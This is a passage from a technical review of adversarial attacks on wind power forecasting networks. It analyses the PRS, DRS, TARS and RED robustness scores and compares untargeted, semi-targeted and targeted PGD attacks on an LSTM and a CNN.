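with positive constants $c$ and $d$. The loss is large when the slope has the wrong sign and falls as the slope moves the right way, so there is a direction to follow from the first step as long as the slope depends on the inputs. For a flat forecast the attacker minimises $c\,m^2$ instead. Luszczynski measures the slope either between the first and last forecast values, which leaves the middle of the forecast largely unaffected, or from the line of best fit through all of them, which alters the overall trend. Neither version needs the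 truth or a target curve. Applied to the two-hour forecaster with $t=+1$, the attack lowers the first input, raises the second and produces (0.5, 0.7), with an RMSE of 0.11 against the truth.

Targeted attacks usually avoid the zero-gradient problem because their loss measures the distance to a target curve that differs from the clean forecast. When the two coincide, the gradient is zero, but the forecast is already what the attacker wants. This happens in the amplitude-limiting attack of Govindarajulu and colleagues whenever the clean forecast is below the threshold.

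## How is the damage scored?

A targeted attack can increase the forecast error without reaching its target, or reach its target without increasing the error. In the two-hour example, the attacker who wanted (0.9, 0.3) moved the forecast only a third of the way there, but the error more than doubled, from 0.05 to 0.11. If the same attacker had aimed at (0.55, 0.55), which turned out to be the true values, lowering each input by 0.017 would have hit the target exactly and made the forecast perfect.

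Researchers can usually evaluate attacks on a classifier by the model's accuracy or the share of attacks that succeed. For a forecaster, they need separate measures of the harm to the victim and the attacker's success. Heinrich and colleagues introduced a score for each, and a third that combines them. All three scores range from 0 for a very vulnerable model to 1 for a very robust one.

### The victim's error

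The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) compares the forecast's error after the attack with its error before. With $\hat y$ for the clean forecast, $\hat y_{adv}$ for the attacked forecast and $y$ for the ground truth, it is

$$\mathrm{PRS}=\min\left(\exp\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y_{adv},y)}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y,y)+\gamma}\right),\;1\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$, which Heinrich and colleagues set to $10^{-10}$, only prevents division by zero. A PRS of 1 means that the attack left the error unchanged or reduced it. The score falls quickly towards 0 as the error grows. It is 0.5 when the attack raises the error by 69 per cent, 0.37 when the error doubles, and 0.14 when it triples.

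In the two-hour example, the untargeted attack multiplies the error by seven, from 0.05 to 0.35, so the PRS is $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025. The semi-targeted attack multiplies it by five, which gives a PRS of 0.018, and the targeted attack multiplies it by 2.24, which gives a PRS of 0.29.

Within a single window, a larger error under attack never gives a higher PRS. The best untargeted attack therefore gives the lowest PRS possible for its budget, both in each window and on average over a test set.

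### The attacker's success

The Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) has the same form, but it measures distance from the adversarial target $y_{adv}$ and puts the distance before the attack on top:

$$\mathrm{DRS}=\min\left(\exp\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y,y_{adv})}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y_{adv},y_{adv})+\gamma}\right),\;1\right)$$

A DRS of 1 means that the attack failed, because the forecast is no closer to the target than it was before the attack, while a DRS of 0 means that the forecast has reached the target. The formula does not use the true values.

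The score is easier to read in terms of the share of the original distance that the attack has closed. If that share is $q$, and $\gamma$ is small enough to ignore, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{DRS}=\exp\left(-\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

The DRS is 0.89 for an attack that covers a tenth of the distance, 0.37 for one that covers half, and 0.05 for one that covers three quarters. The last attack still has a quarter of the distance left, even though its score looks like almost complete success. The targeted attack in the two-hour example reduces the distance from 0.3 to 0.2, so $q$ is one third and the DRS is 0.61.

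A semi-targeted attacker has a band in place of a curve. Heinrich and colleagues measure how far a forecast lies outside the band with a bounded RMSE, which ignores every value within the limits $a_h$ and $b_h$ and otherwise counts the distance to the nearer limit:

$$\mathrm{BRMSE}_{[a,b]}(\hat y)=\sqrt{\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\max(a_h-\hat y_h,\,0)^2+\max(\hat y_h-b_h,\,0)^2\Big)}$$

For a band from 0.7 to 0.8, the forecast (0.9, 0.75) has a bounded RMSE of 0.07. Only its first value counts, and that value is 0.1 too high. The DRS for a semi-targeted attack then uses the bounded RMSE before and after:

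$$\mathrm{DRS}=\min\left(\exp\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{BRMSE}_{[a,b]}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{BRMSE}_{[a,b]}(\hat y_{adv})+\gamma}\right),\;1\right)$$

The clean forecast of 0.6 in both hours lies 0.1 below that band, and the best semi-targeted attack moves it to 0.8, the band's upper limit, so the bounded RMSE falls from 0.1 to zero and the DRS is 0. The PGD version ends slightly outside the band, at 0.804, but its DRS is only $e^{-24}$, which is negligible.

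### Combining the two

The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) is

$$\mathrm{TARS}_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\mathrm{PRS}\cdot\mathrm{DRS}}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{PRS}+\mathrm{DRS}}$$

Heinrich and colleagues modelled the TARS on the F-score, which combines two measures of a classifier's accuracy in the same way. The weight $\beta$ sets how many times as important the DRS is as the PRS. At $\beta=1$ the TARS is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the smaller one, so the TARS is high only when both scores are high. A model with a PRS of 1 and a DRS of 0.02 has a TARS of 0.04, while the ordinary average would be 0.51.

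| Attack in the two-hour example | PRS | DRS | TARS ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.0025 | – | – |
| Semi-targeted, band 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted at (0.9, 0.3) | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

With $\beta=2$ the TARS of the targeted attack rises to 0.50, because the attacker's failure to get near the target counts for more. With $\beta=0.5$ it drops to 0.32.

The untargeted attack has only a PRS, since it has no target or band from which to measure distance. Comparisons of harm should use the PRS of both attacks, not the PRS of one and the TARS of the other. In the table, for example, the semi-targeted attack's TARS of 0 is lower than the untargeted attack's PRS of 0.0025, although the untargeted attack caused more error.

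The TARS also doesn't show which of its two parts is low. If the figures in the earlier case are swapped, so that the PRS is 0.02 and the DRS is 1, the TARS is still 0.04. Here the attack has ruined the forecast without bringing it any closer to the target, whereas in the earlier case the attacker almost got the curve he wanted but the victim's error did not rise. These cases call for different responses, so anyone who reports a TARS should also report the PRS and DRS, as Heinrich and colleagues do. They also recommend computing a separate TARS for each target or band, and analysing the likely threats to decide which targets or bands to test.

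Heinrich and colleagues note that any other non-negative measure of error can replace RMSE in these formulas. The choice changes the scores a good deal. With the mean squared error, the targeted attack in the example multiplies the error by 5 instead of 2.24. For the same forecasts, its PRS falls from 0.29 to 0.018 and its DRS from 0.61 to 0.29. PRS values from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same measure of error.

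### Accurate models lose more

PRS depends on the ratio of two errors, so when an attack adds the same error to an accurate model and an inaccurate one, the accurate model gets the lower score. Suppose one wind power model has a clean error of 2 per cent of capacity, another has 10 per cent, and an attack adds 4 percentage points to each. The first model's PRS is 0.14 and the second's is 0.67. The first model is still the better choice under attack, because its error is 6 per cent and the second's is 14 per cent.

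A defence can also raise the PRS by making the clean error worse. If it raises a model's clean error from 5 to 6 per cent and leaves the attacked error at 12 per cent, the PRS rises from 0.25 to 0.37, even though the model forecasts no better under attack. Adversarial training often reduces clean accuracy, so a rise in PRS after such training is convincing only if the attacked error has also fallen.

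The ratio is most misleading for windows in which the clean forecast is almost exact. On a calm night, a wind farm's forecast might be off by 0.1 per cent of capacity. An attack that raises the error to 1 per cent lowers the PRS to about 0.0001, even though the error is still too small to matter to a grid operator.

DRS has a similar problem, because it depends on how far away the target is. The same shift in the forecast covers a larger share of the distance to a nearby target than to a distant one. If an attack can move a forecast 0.1 closer to any target, its DRS is 0.61 for a target 0.3 away and 0.89 for a target 1.0 away. If DRS is higher for one target than for another, the reason may only be that the first target was further away.

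### Averages over many windows

Heinrich and colleagues calculate the scores for each of the thousands of windows in a test set and then average them. The mean score can be quite different from a score calculated from the average errors. For example, if two windows have clean errors of 1 and 9 per cent and an attack adds 4 percentage points to each, their PRS values are 0.018 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.33. The average error rises from 5 to 9 per cent, which would give a PRS of 0.45.

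The mean PRS can be higher or lower than the PRS calculated from the mean errors. When Heinrich and colleagues ran untargeted PGD, the CNN had a mean PRS of 0.05, but the formula gives 0.0004 for its mean errors. For the LSTM, the mean PRS was 0.79 and the formula gives 0.83. Random noise very slightly lowered the CNN's average error, which would mean a PRS of 1, yet the mean PRS was 0.93. This is possible because each window's PRS is capped at 1, so windows where the noise improves the forecast cannot offset windows where it does damage. Readers who calculate the error from a published PRS will therefore often get the wrong answer, and need the RMSE as well.

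The average TARS over several windows is never higher than the TARS calculated from the average PRS and DRS, because the harmonic mean is a concave function. For example, suppose that the PRS and DRS are 0.9 and 0.1 in one window, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another. Each window has a TARS of 0.18, so the average TARS is also 0.18. But the average PRS and the average DRS are both 0.5, which gives a TARS of 0.5.

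An average also gives little information about how an attack's success is spread across windows. A mean DRS of 0.5 could come from an attack that reaches the target in half of the windows and does nothing in the rest, or from one that always gets about 41 per cent of the way. An attacker who can choose when to attack would much prefer the first. Heinrich and colleagues report percentiles of the TARS as well as the mean for their targeted attacks on the CNN, which helps distinguish such cases.

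### Forecasts that start inside the band

The semi-targeted DRS has a more serious flaw. If the clean forecast already lies within the attacker's band, its bounded RMSE is zero. The fraction in the formula is then zero, the exponential is $e$, and the cap reduces the score to 1, whatever the attack does. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the attack failed, but the attacked forecast may meet all of the attacker's conditions.

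Suppose the attacker in the two-hour example chooses a band from 0.55 to 0.65, because any forecast in that range would look normal. The clean forecast of 0.6 is inside the band. The attack moves both values to 0.65, the worst forecast the band allows, and doubles the error to 0.10. The attack fully succeeds, but the DRS is 1, the PRS is 0.37, and the TARS is 0.54, which suggests a moderately robust model.

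This is a realistic case, since an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has good reason to choose a band around the normal forecast. It may also explain why the CNN's mean DRS under semi-targeted attacks was 0.59 for the lowest band, from zero to a quarter of capacity, but at most 0.18 for the other three. Wind output across a whole country is often below a quarter of capacity, so many of the clean forecasts were probably already in the lowest band.

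The TARS partly makes up for the flaw, because a low PRS lowers it. For the CNN's lowest band, the TARS was only 0.10. Still, the share of attacked forecasts that lie inside the band, compared with the same share for clean forecasts, would better show whether the attacker succeeded.

### Relative Error Deviation

Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 study of foundation models, used a different measure, which they call Relative Error Deviation (RED). It is the change in error divided by the error before the attack, with the sign arranged so that a higher value always means a more effective attack. If $E_{before}$ and $E_{after}$ are the errors of the clean and attacked forecasts against some reference sequence, then

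$$\mathrm{RED}=\frac{E_{after}-E_{before}}{E_{before}+\gamma}\quad\text{(untargeted)},\qquad \mathrm{RED}=\frac{E_{before}-E_{after}}{E_{before}+\gamma}\quad\text{(targeted)}$$

where $\gamma$ is again a small constant. For a targeted attack the reference is the attacker's target, so $E$ measures distance from the target. A RED of zero means that the attack had no effect.

Zhang and colleagues wanted one measure for both kinds of attack, but the untargeted and targeted versions of RED measure different things and have different ranges, so their scores cannot be ranked against each other. Untargeted RED measures how much the attack increased the error, and a value of 2 means that the error tripled. It has no upper limit, and its minimum is −1, when an attack accidentally makes the forecast perfect. Targeted RED measures how far the attack moved the forecast towards its target. Its maximum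 is 1, when the forecast reaches the target, and it has no lower limit because the forecast can move away from the target. In the two-hour example, the untargeted attack has a RED of 6 and the targeted attack has a RED of 0.33, but this does not mean that the untargeted attack was more successful.

RED contains much the same information as Heinrich's scores. When the error measure is the same and the reference is the truth, the PRS of an untargeted attack is $e^{-\mathrm{RED}}$ whenever the error has risen. The targeted RED is $q$, the share of the distance that the attack has closed, which is easier to interpret than the DRS.

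Because the targeted score has no lower limit, a few bad failures can dominate its average. If nine attacks hit their targets exactly and a tenth leaves the forecast ten times as far from its target as before, the scores are nine 1s and one −9, which average zero. The lowest average that Zhang and colleagues report is about −6.2, and a few very bad windows could account for much of that. In untargeted attacks, successes can dominate the average instead.

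Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RED can overstate an attack's effect on a very accurate model, and they also plot the absolute error at different budgets. They measured accuracy by the normalised mean absolute error, which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. Under PGD, the foundation model TimesFM had an average RED of about 30 on daily, weekly and monthly births in the United States, and about 15 on readings from web operations. But its clean error was 0.02 on the births and 0.91 on the web data. Multiplying the averages gives attacked errors of very roughly 0.6 and 14, so the error was much larger on the web data even though the RED was lower.

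Comparisons across models and horizons need similar care. Zhang and colleagues found that short forecasts were usually more susceptible than long ones. They suggest this may be because long forecasts are less accurate to begin with, which makes the relative change smaller. They also think a larger version of TimesFM scored as more robust mainly because its clean forecasts were weak.

### The reference sequence in untargeted RED

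The May 2025 version of the paper, which Zhang and colleagues revised in December, is ambiguous about the reference for untargeted attacks. These attacks push the forecast away from the clean forecast, and the written algorithm also uses the clean forecast as the reference when calculating RED. Taken literally, this would make $E_{before}$ the distance between the clean forecast and itself, which is zero. Every untargeted RED would then be the attacked error divided by a tiny constant, so it would be enormous and never negative.

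Most of the published values instead lie between 0 and 50, and one is −0.01, for a black-box attack on a model called UniTS. A negative value is possible only if the clean forecast had some error that the attack could reduce. Zhang and colleagues also say that PGD raises TimesFM's error to as much as 50 times that of the clean forecast, which matches their highest RED of 48.79 if the clean error is measured against the ground truth. The published figures must therefore be measured against the ground truth, or something very close to it, despite what is written in the algorithm.

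The attack is designed to push the forecast away from its original position, but the RED is based on the forecast's distance from the truth. If the push happens to bring the forecast nearer to the truth, the RED is negative even though the attack did what it was designed to do.

### Other measures of success

Feng and colleagues score their targeted attacks only by the forecast's distance from the target before and after the attack. They report the victim's error for untargeted attacks but not for targeted ones. Their target is $y+0.1|y|$, which raises each value in the sequence by a tenth of its absolute value. Here $y$ must be the true sequence, because if it were the clean forecast, the target would have started closer to that forecast than their results show. A perfect hit would therefore leave each forecast value off by 10 per cent of the true one. On data scaled to a standard deviation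 of about one, that is an average error of roughly 0.1 or less, whereas the clean forecast's average error was 0.405 on one set of hourly transformer readings. As the attack moved the forecast closer to the target, the forecast would eventually have become more accurate, and the reported distances would not reveal this. These experiments show how well an attacker can steer a forecast, but they are not evidence of harm.

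*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), which studies attacks on large language models that forecast energy data, uses the mean absolute error, the mean squared error and $R^2$, and does not count an attack as successful if its effect is marginal. $R^2$ is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. If an accurate model and an inaccurate one are tested on the same data, an attack that adds a given amount of squared error lowers $R^2$ equally for both, because the divisor is the variance of the data. $R^2$ therefore avoids the main weakness of PRS and RED in such comparisons.

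Some attacks alter only selected time steps, so averaging the error over the whole test set hides most of the damage. If the clean errors are all the same size, tripling a tenth of them raises the overall RMSE by only 34 per cent. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues therefore calculate RMSE only over the steps that the attacker altered. Because their attack chooses those steps, the result does not measure the forecaster's general performance. When they compare their attack with ones that do not select steps, they keep the comparison fair by matching the share of steps attacked.

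They also report how easily a detector spots the altered inputs, using the F1-score. This is the harmonic mean of the share of the detector's alarms that are real attacks and the share of attacks that it catches. PRS, DRS and RED don't measure detection, so an attack that any simple data check would stop can score as well on them as one that nobody would notice.

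## How much harm did each attack do to wind power forecasts?

Heinrich and colleagues ran untargeted, semi-targeted and targeted attacks on the same trained forecasters, so the three can be compared directly. The study came out as a preprint in 2023 and as a journal article in 2024. The forecasters were an LSTM for single wind farms and a CNN for the whole of Germany. Both are older designs than the large pretrained models that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2025.

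### The two forecasters

The wind farm data come from GEFCom2014, a public energy-forecasting dataset, and cover ten Australian farms in 2012 and 2013. Heinrich and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each farm on the first 18 months, apart from six weeks kept for validation, and tested it on the last six months. Each network is small, with one layer of 32 units in the encoder and another in the decoder. The encoder reads the farm's measured power output over the past 12 hours. The decoder then forecasts the next eight hours one at a time, using the predicted wind speed at the farm for each hour and its own power forecast for the hour before. The attacker can change only the eight predicted wind speeds used in each forecast.

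The model for Germany is a ResNet-34, a 34-layer CNN developed for image recognition. To forecast one hour, it takes five maps of predicted wind speed, one for that hour and one for each of the four hours before it. Each map has 100 by 85 cells that measure 10 kilometres on a side, so the input contains 42,500 numbers. The network returns the country's onshore wind output for that hour as a share of installed capacity, and it runs eight times to produce an eight-hour forecast. Unlike the LSTM, it never receives past wind power output.

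The German data run from January 2019 to June 2021. Heinrich's team split them into eight overlapping periods and trained a new CNN on each, using the first six months for training and validation and the next three for testing. The test periods do not overlap.

### The attacks

The perturbation budget was 0.15 on standardised wind speeds, or about 0.5 metres per second. Heinrich and colleagues justified it with the power curve of the Enercon E-115, then a very common turbine in Germany. Even where that curve is steepest, a change of 0.5 metres per second alters the turbine's output by no more than 10 per cent of its rated power. If a forecaster responded to wind exactly as the turbine does, an attack could not change its forecast by more than that amount.

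The baseline was the worst of 100 draws of random noise. All the other attacks used PGD with 100 steps. The semi-targeted attacks used four bands of possible output: low (0 to 25 per cent of capacity), medium (25 to 50), high (50 to 75) and very high (75 to 100). The targeted attacks used a rising, a falling, a constant and a zigzag curve, all drawn by hand. The first three represent realistic scenarios, and the zigzag tests how freely an attacker can shape a forecast.

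### Noise and untargeted attacks

The RMSE figures here are percentages of installed capacity, averaged over the ten farms for the LSTM and over the eight test periods for the CNN.

| Attack | LSTM: RMSE | LSTM: PRS | CNN: RMSE | CNN: PRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.90 | – | 5.24 | – |
| Random noise | 13.01 | 0.96 | 5.22 | 0.93 |
| Untargeted PGD | 15.30 | 0.79 | 46.18 | 0.05 |

The untargeted attack raised the LSTM's error by 19 per cent and multiplied the CNN's by almost nine. The CNN's error was less than half the LSTM's before the attack and three times as large afterwards, so the gap between the two is not explained by the fact that PRS penalises accurate models more heavily.

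The attack also changed the CNN's forecasts far more than the change in wind warranted. The forecasts were off by about 5 per cent of capacity without the attack and about 46 per cent with it, so the attack must have moved them by at least 41 per cent of capacity on average. Based on the turbine's power curve, the change in wind would alter output by at most 10 per cent of capacity.

An error of 46 per cent is more than twice what German turbines usually produce. Onshore turbines there have averaged 20.2 per cent of capacity since 2015, according to a research note from the Bundestag, the German parliament. Always forecasting zero would therefore give an average error of only about 20 per cent. The CNN can hardly forecast less than zero, because its last step shrinks negative values. To reach an average error of 46 per cent, the attack must therefore have made many of the forecasts much too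 high. Some may have been physically impossible, since nothing in the network keeps its output below 100 per cent of capacity.

Random noise with the same maximum size had almost no effect on either model. The CNN's average error fell from 5.24 to 5.22, although the attacker kept the most damaging of 100 draws. In some windows, then, all 100 draws must have improved the forecast, which suggests that noise tends to shift this network's output in the same direction each time. Testing the CNN by adding random errors to its weather maps would not have revealed a problem.

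### The three goals side by side

For the other attacks, Heinrich and colleagues report PRS, which measures harm to the victim; DRS, which measures the attacker's success; and TARS, which combines the two. They don't report RMSE for these attacks, so harm can only be compared across the three goals using PRS.

| Attack | LSTM: PRS | LSTM: DRS | LSTM: TARS | CNN: PRS | CNN: DRS | CNN: TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
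| Untargeted | 0.79 | – | – | 0.05 | – | – |
| Semi-targeted, low | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Semi-targeted, medium | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Semi-targeted, high | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Semi-targeted, very high | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Targeted, rising | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Targeted, falling | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
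| Targeted, constant | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Targeted, zigzag | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The abstract calls the LSTM fairly robust because its TARS was above 0.78 "for all adversarial attacks investigated". But the untargeted attack, which harmed the LSTM the most, has no TARS, so the claim can't include it.

### The wind farm model

Attacks with more specific goals did less harm to the LSTM's forecasts. PRS was 0.79 for the untargeted attack, 0.86 or 0.87 for the semi-targeted attacks and 0.88 to 0.90 for the targeted ones. The gap between the untargeted and semi-targeted attacks is large compared with the standard deviation between farms, about 0.02. The gap between the semi-targeted and targeted attacks is small, with a difference of only 0.01 between the "very high" band and the rising curve.

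The targeted attacks moved the forecasts only a small part of the way towards their target curves. The shift would have been about 9 to 12 per cent of the distance if every window had responded alike.

Access to the actual output may explain much of this order. The untargeted attack uses it, so it can always push the forecast further in the direction of its existing error. A targeted attack pushes the forecast towards its target curve, which sometimes makes the forecast more accurate.

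To estimate the size of this effect, suppose a forecast is always off by 12.9 points, half the time too high and half the time too low, and the attacker can move it by 2.4 points. An attacker who knows the true value raises the error to 15.3 every time, for a PRS of 0.83. An attacker who only wants a higher forecast raises half of the errors to 15.3 and reduces the other half to 10.5. The average error stays at 12.9, but the PRS is 0.92, because windows where the forecast improved don't offset those where it got worse.

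These two values are not far from the real ones, 0.79 and 0.88 to 0.90. The targeted attacks may therefore have hardly changed the LSTM's average error, and its PRS may have fallen below 1 mainly because the score ignores the improvements. The RMSE under targeted attack would show whether this is the case.

Semi-targeted attacks fall in the middle. This fits the same reasoning, since the true values affect them mainly once the forecast is inside the band.

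Heinrich and colleagues also repeated a targeted attack on one example forecast with budgets of 0.15, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The forecast closely matched the target only at 3.0, which is twenty times the main budget and allows wind speed changes of about 10 metres per second, the difference between a light breeze and a strong one. The altered wind speeds often had a similar shape to the power forecast that the attacker wanted, so to make the model predict a rise in power, the attacker more or less had to feed it a rise in wind. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's behaviour is physically correct even under attack.

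### The Germany model

The CNN's results do not follow the same order. PRS was 0.05 for the untargeted attack, 0.03 to 0.12 for the semi-targeted attacks and 0.07 to 0.22 for the targeted ones, so the ranges overlap. (The 0.03 is lower than any semi-targeted attack could score against an exact untargeted one, so PGD must have missed some of the worst perturbations.)

When an attack can move a forecast by 40 per cent of capacity, the harm depends mostly on where the attacker moves it, and a small initial error in either direction matters little. Across the four bands, PRS falls steadily from 0.12 for the lowest to 0.03 for the highest. This is expected in a country where turbines produce a fifth of their capacity on average, because a forecast in the top band is usually the furthest from actual output.

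The targeted attacks brought the forecasts very close to their target curves. The zigzag, which was not chosen for its realism, had the lowest mean DRS, 0.00 after rounding. A window in which the attack covers three quarters of the distance to the target or less has a DRS of at least 0.05, and if more than about a tenth of the windows were like that, the mean would round to 0.01 or higher. The attack therefore covered more than three quarters of the distance in at least roughly nine out of ten windows.

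Yet the zigzag attack also had the highest PRS of any PGD attack on the CNN, 0.22. Once a forecast follows the attacker's curve, the victim's error is the distance between that curve and the actual output, so the attacker's choice of curve largely determines the error. The zigzag apparently lay closer to the actual output than the other three curves, at least in enough windows to raise the average score. A grid operator who looked only at forecast errors would rank this as the mildest of the four targeted attacks, although it gave the attacker the most control.

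A mean PRS of 0.22 is still bad. Given the score's exponential formula, it means that the error grew by a factor of at least about 2.5 on average, with windows where the error fell counted as unchanged.

The differences in absolute error between the other goals are harder to determine. PRS falls to 0.018 when the error grows fivefold and to practically zero when it grows tenfold. A mean PRS of 0.05 or 0.07 therefore comes largely from the windows with the least relative damage, so two attacks with similar means could have quite different average errors.

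The targeted attacks worked on most windows. For each of the four curves, at least three quarters of the windows had a TARS below 0.0000005. Heinrich and colleagues show one attack in detail, in which the target was the rising curve and the attacked forecast ended up much closer to that curve than to the actual output. The attack raised the wind speed in some places on the weather map and lowered it in others, always by less than 0.5 metres per second. The changes are visible when the original and altered maps are side by side, but most are inconspicuous.

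### The low band

The low band's mean DRS of 0.59 does not fit this pattern. If that figure is correct, the attacker often failed to get a forecast below 25 per cent of capacity, yet the same model followed the falling curve almost perfectly, with a DRS of 0.01.

A more likely explanation is that many clean forecasts were already in the low band, where the score is always 1. This is an inference, since the study does not give their share. If the other windows scored between 0.04 and 0.18, as the remaining bands did on average, then 50 to 57 per cent of the clean forecasts must have started in the low band.

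That is quite plausible for German wind power, where average output is only 20.2 per cent of capacity. The Max Planck Society's *Wind energy supplies almost three quarters of expected electrical energy* reports on a study of the years 2000 to 2014, in which researchers calculated that turbines would average only about 25 per cent of capacity even under ideal conditions. They attribute this to the uneven distribution of wind speeds. When much of the power comes from a few windy periods, output is below average in most hours.

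The same effect may be present to a lesser degree in the medium band's score of 0.18, so the CNN was probably easier to steer in both bands than its DRS suggests. The PRS does not have this problem, and its value of 0.12 for the low band shows that the attacker did a lot of harm without needing an unusual forecast.

### Limits of the experiment

All of these results concern wind power. Comparing attack goals within each model is sound, but the two forecasters differ in architecture, data, inputs and the size of the area they cover, so the experiment cannot show why one did so much worse than the other. There is little comparable evidence from other fields. *FABLE* (2025), which develops a targeted attack on deep-learning weather forecasts and uses the same three categories, notes that researchers attacking traffic forecasts have mainly developed untargeted methods.

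*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on renewable-energy forecasts because each dealt with a single forecasting goal in a single region. Both models here fit that description, although Heinrich and colleagues did vary the attacker's goal. The paper also objects that earlier attackers could directly change the output of a forecasting system or the records of past generation. This objection applies here because the wind speeds that Heinrich's attackers altered were weather forecasts. The paper presents corrupting weather observations as a more realistic method of attack.

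Every attack except noise was a version of PGD with full access to the model. Another method might have found worse perturbations, so the scores do not guarantee the same robustness against a better attack. The untargeted and semi-targeted attacks also used the actual power output, which no real attacker would have. This probably made little difference for the CNN, because its clean forecasts were close to the actual output, but it may have mattered a great deal for the LSTM, whose clean error was several times larger than the increase the attack caused.

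Almost all the figures are for one budget. The single example with larger budgets shows that the LSTM's forecasts can be steered if the budget is large enough. It does not show how PRS and DRS change in between, or whether the order of the three goals stays the same. The study also did not test smaller budgets on the CNN, so it does not show how small a budget would be enough to attack that model.

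The measured harm of targeted attacks also depends on the target curves. On the CNN, PRS varied by a factor of three between the rising curve and the zigzag, so another set of curves could have made these attacks look considerably more or less harmful. Heinrich and colleagues selected their four curves by hand and would like to see methods that generate realistic ones automatically.

Finally, the forecaster had no detector to screen its inputs. A band keeps the forecast believable but doesn't hide the changes to the input. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting* that most attacks on renewable-energy forecasts don't account for detection and may therefore fail where operators check their data. They trained a detector that tries to reconstruct each input and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of tampering. Their attack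 adds that error to the PGD objective with an adjustable weight, so the attacker can trade some damage for a better chance of going unnoticed.

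## Why did the CNN fail where the LSTM held?

The two forecasters in the wind experiment differed in much more than architecture, so the results do not show that convolutional networks are more fragile than LSTMs. The attacker could alter only eight of the LSTM's 20 input numbers. The other 12 were recent measurements of the farm's output, so the forecast also depended on data the attacker could not change. With the CNN, the attacker could alter all 42,500 inputs used to forecast each hour. An eight-hour forecast used 12 different maps, or 102,000 numbers.

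Heinrich and colleagues also trained each LSTM on more data, about 12,000 hours compared with about 3,800 for each CNN. The LSTM had about 600 training hours for each input number, while the CNN had 11 input numbers for each training hour. The tasks were unequal too, because errors at individual farms partly cancel in the national total that the CNN forecast. This probably helps to explain why the CNN was more accurate before the attack.

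### The number of inputs

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the CNN was vulnerable because it had so many inputs. They cite a study in which attacks were more effective against classifiers with more inputs, and note that operational models often add air pressure, temperature and humidity, which would give an attacker even more inputs to alter. They did not test this explanation, for example by training the CNN on coarser maps.

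The number of inputs might matter. In a linear model, an attacker can move the output by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the example with four scaled readings. That sum can grow as inputs are added. For a deep network, this limit gives only a rough sense of scale.

The untargeted attack, with a budget of 0.15, moved the CNN's forecasts by at least 41 per cent of capacity on average. A linear model would need absolute weights totalling 0.41/0.15, or about 2.7, to move that far. If 42,500 inputs share that total, the average weight is 0.000064. Raising the wind in one cell by one standard deviation, about 3.3 metres per second, would then shift the forecast by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so checking the cells one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. If only eight inputs share the total, the average weight is 0.34, and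 the same rise in one input shifts the forecast by 34 percentage points. Weights that large would usually cause obvious errors in ordinary weather, so training would tend to reduce them.

### Why size alone is not enough

A model with many inputs can still be very stable. If it takes a plain average of $n$ inputs, each weight is $1/n$ and the weights add up to 1, so the attacker can move the output by at most $\epsilon$, whether $n$ is 8 or 42,500.

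National wind output behaves much like an average, because each turbine responds to the wind at its own site. A change in wind within the budget alters each turbine's output by at most 10 per cent of its rated power, so it can alter the national total by at most 10 per cent of capacity. In a linear model that stayed within this limit, the absolute weights would sum to at most 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, however many cells the map had. The CNN's response was at least four times too strong, and the size of the map alone does not explain that.

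Having many inputs makes a model vulnerable when their weights have mixed signs and their effects cancel in normal weather. Suppose a linear model takes the average wind over one map of 8,500 cells and multiplies it by 0.6. An attack that changes each cell by up to 0.15 can then move the forecast by 9 points at most. Adding 0.00025 to the weight of every second cell, in a chessboard pattern, and subtracting 0.00025 from the others hardly changes the forecasts, because neighbouring cells usually have similar wind speeds and the changes almost cancel. But the sum of the absolute weights rises from 0.6 to 2.1, so the same attack can now move the forecast by 32 points. Random errors of plus or minus 0.15 in every cell would typically move it by only 0.4 points. Like the CNN, the altered model is accurate and barely reacts to noise, but fails badly under attack.

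Ordinary training does little to remove such a pattern, because the pattern barely raises the error on the training data. A linear model with 42,500 weights, trained on 3,800 hours of data, has at least 38,700 independent ways to change its weights without altering any training forecast. The comparison with the CNN is loose, because a convolutional network reuses the same filters across the map and cannot set a separate weight for each cell.

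Much of what the maps contain also has little direct bearing on German wind power. They cover an area of 1,000 by 850 kilometres, more than twice the size of Germany, and four of the five maps used for each forecast value show earlier hours. So fewer than a tenth of the inputs describe the wind over Germany in the hour the CNN is forecasting. The other inputs may help the network indirectly, but German turbines don't respond to them in that hour, and the attacker can alter all of them.

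In Heinrich and colleagues' example of an altered map, the attack raised the wind in some places and lowered it in others, which fits the idea that the CNN gave different places weights of opposite sign. If the CNN responded as turbines do, changes in one direction would have been enough, because more wind does not reduce a turbine's output until storm protection sets in. But the example is weak evidence, because PGD changes the wind in cells with negligible weight as readily as in important ones.

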